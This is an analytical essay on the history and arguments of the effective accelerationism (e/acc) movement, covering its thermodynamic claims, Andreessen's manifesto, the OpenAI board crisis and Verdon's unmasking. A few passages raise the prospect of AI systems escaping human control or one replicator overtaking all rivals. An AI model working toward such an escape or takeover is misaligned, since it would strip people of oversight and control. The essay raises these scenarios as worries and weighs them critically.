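The founders describe what the universe favours, then tell readers to follow its "will". A commenter under *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* applied this reasoning to a doctor who could treat your mother's cancer but won't, because the universe wills that the disease consume her and return her nitrogen, carbon and phosphorus to the ecosystem. Even if the doctor explained correctly how the nutrients would cycle, refusing to treat her would still be monstrous, because a description of what nature tends to do gives nobody a reason to help it.

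The comparison is slightly unfair. The founders don't want people to accept every natural process, only to promote the growth of life and intelligence, which a doctor does by curing a patient. But this defence singles out one natural tendency as good, and that judgement comes from the founders rather than from physics. A change of wording in the notes hides this step. The opening points describe matter turning free energy into entropy, but the later passage on the will of the universe describes civilisation turning free energy into "utility". Utility sounds good by definition, whereas hardly anyone wants more entropy for its own sake.

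One of Verdon's two lines of argument to Fridman in December 2023 was that resisting growth is futile. He said that whatever arrangement of matter grows most will prevail, so people can join in or get left behind and "move back in the forest". He compared thermodynamics to gravity, which people must obey whether or not they believe in it. But people still build stairs and aeroplanes, because gravity limits what they can do without determining what they do. Verdon also allowed that the tendency is statistical and that "we're not on stiff rails". If so, people have some choice and need a reason to choose growth.

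Verdon's other argument is an ordinary moral one. Like Andreessen, he argued that growth spares people from fighting over how to divide what they have. He added that a bigger civilisation could support far more future people, and that people alive now have a responsibility to them. When Fridman asked what e/acc stands for, Verdon said that the process of adaptation that produced humanity "is good and we should keep it going", and called this the core thesis. This is an openly stated value judgement that many people will at least partly share, and its persuasiveness doesn't depend on England's work on thermodynamics.

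Drawing on physics, Verdon proposed measuring civilisation by the energy it uses, a quantity he considered objective and hard to game. He said that effective altruists instead try to maximise pleasant feeling, which leads them to worry about the pain of farmed shrimp and might end with everyone wired up to a pleasure machine. *What the F\* is e/acc?*, a later Substack post that Fridman read from, lists harnessing more energy as the movement's first goal, with nuclear fission as the short-term means. The later goals are growth in population and the economy, artificial general intelligence, and travel to other planets and stars. Energy use is easier to measure than happiness, but it is also easy to game, since a country could raise its score by heating empty buildings.

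### Conscious machines and a single winner

The post-humanism in the notes follows from the same reasoning. If intelligence matters because it captures energy, and most free energy lies outside the solar system, then human bodies are a poor vehicle for it. The founders compare attachment to the human form with the old belief that the Earth was the centre of the universe. They add that if all our ancestral species had feared evolutionary forks, humans would never have appeared. However, no ancestral species had the choice, and several of our closest relatives are extinct, including the Neanderthals, who would have had reason to fear such a fork.

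Effective altruists may find this hard to dismiss. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* observed that utilitarians who reject any special status for humans more or less have to accept that maximising consciousness could be good even if humanity isn't preserved. The commenter had at first thought that a major point of the e/acc manifesto was to expose this. The argument works against that kind of utilitarian, but not against anyone who cares about particular people or thinks that replacing someone with a happier successor wrongs the person replaced.

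Verdon's position in the Fridman interview was gentler. He expected humans to augment themselves with AI and to live alongside AI systems not derived from biology. Fridman raised the researcher Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection favours AIs over humans. Verdon answered that customers select the AIs, because companies run the models people find useful, and he compared this to how people turned wolves into dogs. Dogs became tame because humans controlled their food and breeding. The comparison holds as long as humans have similar control over AI, which Hendrycks worries they will lose.

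All of this assumes that the successors will have experiences. If they were unconscious, an expanding civilisation of machines would fail even by swarthy's standard, because the light of consciousness would have gone out. The founders address this possibility in one sentence of the notes, writing that nobody need worry about "zombie" intelligences because these would be at a thermodynamic and evolutionary disadvantage to conscious ones. In philosophy, a zombie is a being that behaves exactly as a conscious person does but feels nothing. Selection acts on behaviour and the resources it uses, so a zombie in that strict sense would have no disadvantage. If the founders only mean very capable machines that happen to be unconscious, they need to show that consciousness does some useful job with fewer resources than the alternatives. Their only support is their earlier suggestion, made without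 evidence, that consciousness appears when intelligence grows large enough.

In July 2026 the pseudonymous account roon objected that one replicator could take nearly everything. By Fisher's arithmetic, a newcomer that starts as one part in a million and doubles relative to all its rivals each generation makes up more than 99 percent of the total after 27 generations. Real ecosystems often avoid this because species live on different resources, or because common species attract more predators and disease. A replicator that could use every resource and fight off every rival would not face these limits, and the competition the founders recommend would end the variety they value.

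Verdon had given Fridman reasons to doubt such an outcome. He thought AI would need slow and costly experiments to learn to control matter, which would prevent a sudden leap. He said that one central intelligence had never been the best way to run anything, and that whenever one AI company had pulled ahead, others had caught up. These reasons, drawn from engineering and recent business history, make it reasonable to expect rivals to last a while. Verdon also called concentrating AI in very few hands one of the biggest existential risks, and wanted people to keep open-source models close behind the leaders. If people have to work to keep that balance, the process the notes tell readers to have faith in doesn't reliably produce it.

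## How the label spread from mid-2022 to December 2023

At the end of 2022 e/acc was still a small Twitter joke with a few earnest believers. Know Your Meme describes its success in those months as "moderate virality". Its examples include two tweets from October 2022, one with more than 170 likes and one with more than 200, about as many as the flag design had drawn in June. Even these figures overstate e/acc's popularity in 2022, since the editors seem to have counted the likes around April 2023, a month after the founders' Space with Andreessen, and presumably picked tweets that had done well.

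In *The Automation Race*, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose recalled in December 2023 that he had first heard of e/acc about a year earlier. It seemed to him to consist mainly of bored tech workers talking late at night, and he wrote it off as "a fringe novelty". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, may have noticed it before Roose and most other journalists did, though he never called himself e/acc. The Free Press dates his joking reply to a Beff Jezos tweet, "you cannot outaccelerate me", to 2022.

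### A tag anyone could wear

Supporters joined by adding "e/acc" to the end of their Twitter display names, which put the label beside everything they posted, including replies to strangers. Nobody approved new members or checked whether they had read the founding posts. Malcolm Collins, a campaigner for higher birth rates who was looking for allies, told Dodds, in *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future* (2024), that e/acc didn't seem to have conferences, meetings or foundations.

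The label committed people to so little that they could use it for quite different things, none of which followed from the physics in the founding posts. Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, told Dodds that it meant using the wealth progress creates to repair the harm progress does. Rohan Pandey, an AI research engineer, spoke of carrying out the "thermodynamic will of the universe". Augustus Doricko, the 23-year-old founder of a cloud-seeding company, told The Free Press that e/acc was his generation's revolt against a "death cult" of apocalyptic thinking, including about climate change. Chris Prucha, a co-founder of the software company Notion, called GrowSF the "first physical manifestation" of e/acc. GrowSF campaigns for more housing, better maths teaching and a well-funded police force in San Francisco.

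Supporters also made their own versions of the label. Santiago Cortés counted at least seven by December 2023 and quoted a Twitter user who called such tags "pronouns for tech people". An OpenAI employee drew the logo, an exponential curve, and Beff Jezos ran a merchandise shop.

Ruby Justice Thelot, a design lecturer whom Santiago Cortés quotes, compared the tag to naming your university in your profile, with the added attraction of "a common enemy". Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave Dodds a harsher explanation. He called e/acc a balm for highly paid researchers who were automating other people's jobs and wanted a cosmic story in which they were the heroes. Hendrycks was hardly neutral, but Beff Jezos had approvingly described a similar appeal in a Space in 2023, which The New Atlantis quotes: "let's make an ideology where the engineers and builders are heroes".

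### FTX, ChatGPT and the pause letter

FTX went bankrupt on 11 November 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. The events were so close together that their dates alone can't show which did more to spread e/acc.

The damage FTX did to effective altruism is well documented. A year later, in *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*, Lichtenberg (2023) explained EA to Fortune's readers as a theory that Bankman-Fried had made infamous. It is much harder to find anyone who took up e/acc because of FTX. Bayeslord's complaints about Bankman-Fried explain why the founders disliked EA, but not why other people joined them. The collapse probably made a joke at EA's expense easier to enjoy, but the only evidence for this is the timing.

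There is a stronger case that ChatGPT helped the label spread. Asparouhova argues in The New Atlantis that its success turned AI safety from a niche subculture into an unlikely public face of the controversy, and spread caution to many more start-up founders and engineers. Because the opponents of e/acc's founders had become famous, an answer to them had a larger audience. Roose likewise counts e/acc among the splinter groups of the AI boom.

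But Asparouhova thinks e/acc appealed to technologists who had nothing to do with AI because of the public backlash against their industry after the 2016 US election, which left many of them ashamed of their work. She doesn't think arguments about AI can explain that appeal. Her essay welcomes e/acc and relies on interpretation rather than a survey, but supporters like Doricko and Prucha fit her account well. If she is right, the people ChatGPT brought to e/acc already had a grievance.

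On 11 March 2023, before the pause letter appeared, the founders debated Nathan Labenz, an entrepreneur who hosts a podcast about AI, in the Moment of Zen podcast episode *Effective Accelerationism and the AI Safety Debate*. The episode ran for more than two hours, and the objections began after 56 minutes. Labenz's side had a chapter of about eighteen minutes called "The case for AI safety". Later chapters covered whether humans were now in the position of the Neanderthals, and whether society would botch AI as it had botched nuclear power. Unlike most of the Spaces, the debate was recorded, so newcomers could find it later.

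The Future of Life Institute published its open letter later that month. Its signatories, who included Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, asked laboratories to stop developing systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to step in if the laboratories refused. The Moment of Zen debate and Andreessen's appearance in the Space of 3 March both came before the letter, so it can't have caused them. But the founders now had a concrete proposal to oppose, whereas in the March Space Bayeslord had needed prompting to name any policies the decels wanted. Asparouhova presents the letter as an example of the self-doubt e/acc was reacting to, but she names nobody who adopted the tag because of it. More tags and the first press articles followed within months, which suggests that the letter helped the label spread but doesn't prove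 it.

### Investors and reporters

According to Roose, e/acc began to look different when Andreessen and others like him turned up in its Spaces. In March, Andreessen had been unsure whether he was a full effective accelerationist. By September, The Irish Times (2023) had reported that "e/acc" appeared in both his profile and that of Garry Tan, the president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator.

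Asparouhova adds Prucha, Ciaran Lee (a co-founder of the software company Intercom) and Jim O'Neill (a science investor and former US official). She writes that e/acc had "caught the attention" of these five men and that some of them used the tag, which is not enough to count all five as members. The Free Press reports that Tan had invested in Verdon's company, Extropic. His support may have been sincere, but the investment makes it less independent evidence of the movement's appeal.

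Well-known names gave journalists a reason to write about a Twitter subculture. Business Insider's article of 28 July 2023, one of the earliest in a large outlet, named Andreessen in its headline. In October, The Information quoted the phrase "It's a Cult" in a headline. The Irish Times called e/acc the latest obscure philosophy and remarked on the many different explanations of it. For most of 2023, then, reporters assumed they were introducing e/acc to their readers.

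### The Techno-Optimist Manifesto

On 16 October Andreessen (2023) set out his beliefs in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, in about 5,200 words, most of them in short lines beginning "We believe". In place of footnotes, he ended with a list of "Patron Saints of Techno-Optimism" whose work he recommended. @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord come before Adam Smith and Friedrich Hayek because the list is alphabetical by first name and the @ sign sorts before the letter A. Their inclusion was a considerable compliment from one of the best-known investors in technology. @zestular and @creatine_cycle are not on the list.

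The list doesn't connect the founders to any particular idea, and the phrases "effective accelerationism" and "e/acc" don't appear in the text. Andreessen credits the "techno-capital machine" to Nick Land and cites Hayek on the failure of central planning.

Much of the content would still have been familiar to readers of the July 2022 notes. Andreessen calls the market economy "a form of intelligence" and says he believes in "embracing variance". He wants everyone to have as much energy as people in rich countries, and then a thousand times more, with nuclear fission as the immediate means. He also expects humanity to settle other planets. Andreessen may have taken some of this from the founders, but he had been publishing essays in praise of technology since 2011 and had read some of the same authors. "Variance" is the most likely borrowing, because it was a favorite word of the founders.

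Andreessen's manifesto leaves out the founders' post-humanism and their physics, with no mention of entropy, dissipative adaptation or the will of the universe. The founders were willing to see intelligence leave human bodies behind, whereas Andreessen calls the techno-capital machine perhaps "the most pro-human thing there is" and insists that people will always be "the masters of technology". The founders also said that nobody could stop the acceleration, but Andreessen defines accelerationism as a deliberate effort to keep it going. He complains that bad ideas "effectively outlawed" nuclear fission, which, if true, means that a society can stop a technology, at least for decades.

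Andreessen was more hostile to AI safety work than Beff Jezos and Bayeslord, who had repeatedly said they supported work on alignment. He lists "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "risk management" among the names of what he describes as a sixty-year campaign of demoralisation, and writes that preventable deaths caused by slowing AI are "a form of murder". He does not account for deaths that rushing AI might cause.

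404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* later presented Andreessen's manifesto as a formal statement of what executives and Twitter accounts like @BasedBeffJezos were already saying. That description fits the economics and the mood, but readers who discovered the movement through Andreessen would have missed its founders' strangest beliefs. The manifesto also put off some people who wanted growth. In October, the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein, a prominent advocate of building more, wrote that contempt for so much of society would turn people against the politics of growth. Fortune (2023) reported this as a criticism of e/acc as a whole.

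### The fight over OpenAI

On 6 November hundreds of people filled a three-storey San Francisco nightclub for a party called "Keep AI Open", which Roose describes as e/acc's coming-out bash. Grimes DJed under a banner reading "Accelerate or Die". According to Dodds, she disagreed with the movement and told people she was playing in "enemy territory". Dodds also reports that Extropic co-sponsored the event.

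Eleven days later OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Some of its members had ties to effective altruism, and within hours e/acc supporters were blaming those ties for the dismissal. Lichtenberg reports that Andreessen posted "E/acc!" on the Saturday and that Beff Jezos accused effective altruists of having planned to infiltrate and subvert. He also advised his followers to make sure their own boards were "e/acc-friendly". Altman was back as chief executive by the following Wednesday.

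Of the four events, this crisis has the clearest evidence of introducing new readers to the name. Citation Needed dates the phrase's entry into the mainstream to the crisis, and articles like Lichtenberg's had to explain e/acc to explain the weekend. The Free Press described the crisis as a contest for Silicon Valley's soul that left the e/accs in control. It quoted an unnamed source who said that almost all of the 770 employees who threatened to resign were "of the e/acc mindset". But they could also have signed the letter for other reasons, such as loyalty to Altman or the value of their shares.

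The explanation that made e/acc newsworthy was probably wrong, or at least much too simple. A person familiar with the board's thinking told Dodds that existential risk had played little part in the decision, and that the directors mainly worried that Altman was gathering power within the company and escaping their oversight. This account also rests on one anonymous source, who may have had an interest in making the board look sensible, but later reporting on workers' complaints about Altman's honesty gives it some support. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Verdon drew the opposite lesson, that a couple of board members had had enough power to wreck an important company. He and the board may both have feared concentrated power but disagreed about who had too much of it.

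### Forbes names Beff Jezos

Forbes identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon on 1 December 2023, after the National Center for Media Forensics at the University of Colorado Denver had confirmed that their voices matched. Verdon told the Lex Fridman Podcast that the journalists had also gone through financial filings and his private Facebook account. He said that a first reporter, who did not have the whole story, contacted him that Thursday, and that his investors then warned him Forbes had worked out everything, including his company. He said he felt cornered and confirmed his identity.

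Forbes said that naming Verdon was in the public interest. He took this to mean that he had become a legitimate target by reaching 50,000 followers, and he asked where anyone could draw such a line. More broadly, he argued that pseudonyms let people criticise the powerful. He thought AI companies paid attention to what his community said about them and would now know where to apply pressure to silence him. He argued that exposing people's identities suppresses speech if everyone who builds a following against established interests can expect it.

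That is a serious argument for people with jobs to lose, as Verdon once had at Google. It is weaker in his case, because of his hidden stake in AI hardware rather than his follower count. Readers had good reason to want to know about that stake, especially once Extropic had helped pay for the movement's biggest party. Exposure also didn't silence him. He soon announced $14.1 million of investment in Extropic, according to The Free Press, and later that month he talked to Fridman for hours. Roose saw no loss of enthusiasm among his followers. It is impossible to know how many others decided against opening an account like his.

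The following day, Gina Raimondo, the US Secretary of Commerce, spoke at the Reagan National Defense Forum in California. In *‘We cannot let China get these chips’*, Martin (2023) reported mainly on her request for more money to enforce limits on chip exports. Raimondo also brought up a Silicon Valley view that she described as "move fast and break things" and "effective acceleration", and said that "we can't embrace that with AI". She got the name slightly wrong and combined it with an old Facebook motto. Nothing in the coverage suggests that she was responding to Forbes. She was in charge of American chip exports, and the founders had named control over chips as the greatest threat to acceleration in March.

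Dylan Dean, a software engineer, replied in The National Interest's *Commerce Secretary Antagonizes Chip Manufacturers Amid Conflicting AI Messaging* that if AI is that dangerous, America has even more reason to stay ahead of China, and if it isn't, there is no reason to slow down. His argument leaves out Commerce Secretary Raimondo's position, which was to hold China back while making American companies more careful. Those aims were consistent, though her plan might not have worked.

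### How big it was

By December 2023 e/acc was highly visible, but its supporters were very hard to count. Santiago Cortés reports that the Beff Jezos account had 67,100 followers shortly after the Forbes article. If Verdon's figure of 50,000 was accurate, about a quarter of those followers had arrived within days, perhaps out of curiosity. Follower counts also include people who follow an account to argue with it. Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of profiles with the e/acc tag, and such a count would include both committed believers and people who liked the joke.

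The Free Press reported that Spaces which began with fewer than ten listeners now drew up to 10,000, several times a week. That figure is a maximum, and listening online takes little effort. Attendance in person was far lower, with hundreds at the nightclub, where Grimes was an attraction, and about 65 at a gathering that Pandey organised. Asparouhova mentions what she calls an informal Twitter poll, in which e/acc supporters split about evenly between left and right. The poll reflects only the politics of the people who chose to answer, and doesn't measure how many supporters there were.

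The movement's influence on policy is a separate question. Roose writes that officials in Washington were warning about its growing influence, and that its supporters took this as proof they had trolled the right people. The clear example is Raimondo's remark, which shows that a cabinet member had heard of e/acc's supporters and disagreed with them. In the same months, President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety and the European Union agreed on new rules for AI. The Free Press, which was friendly to e/acc, thought e/acc's EA rivals dominated the discussion in Washington.

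### The story as Verdon tells it now

In the 2026 Manifold interview, Verdon gave a shorter, simpler history. He met Bayeslord and the others in Spaces, and after one long conversation they wrote down some notes, which became the first post. He and Bayeslord then wrote "a proper manifesto" in what he called his last two weeks of holiday before founding Extropic. He said it went viral. Andreessen, Tan, the investor Balaji Srinivasan and many others then joined the e/acc camp.

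In this version he includes the earlier post and its other authors, whom he had left out when he spoke to Fridman. He also describes the July post and the endorsements as if they happened close together, although Andreessen's public support came at least eight months later, after the collapse of FTX, the release of ChatGPT and many more tweets. The response may have felt "viral" to people used to an audience of ten. When an interviewer asked how being exposed by Forbes had changed things, he told the origin story and did not discuss Forbes.

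He now measures success by policy. As evidence that his side had won, at least for now, he said the current US administration had been "more or less fair on AI", though he thought this might be starting to reverse. He believes the outcome would have been much worse without e/acc. But that administration came to power in an election about many things besides AI, and large companies with their own reasons to oppose regulation had been lobbying throughout.
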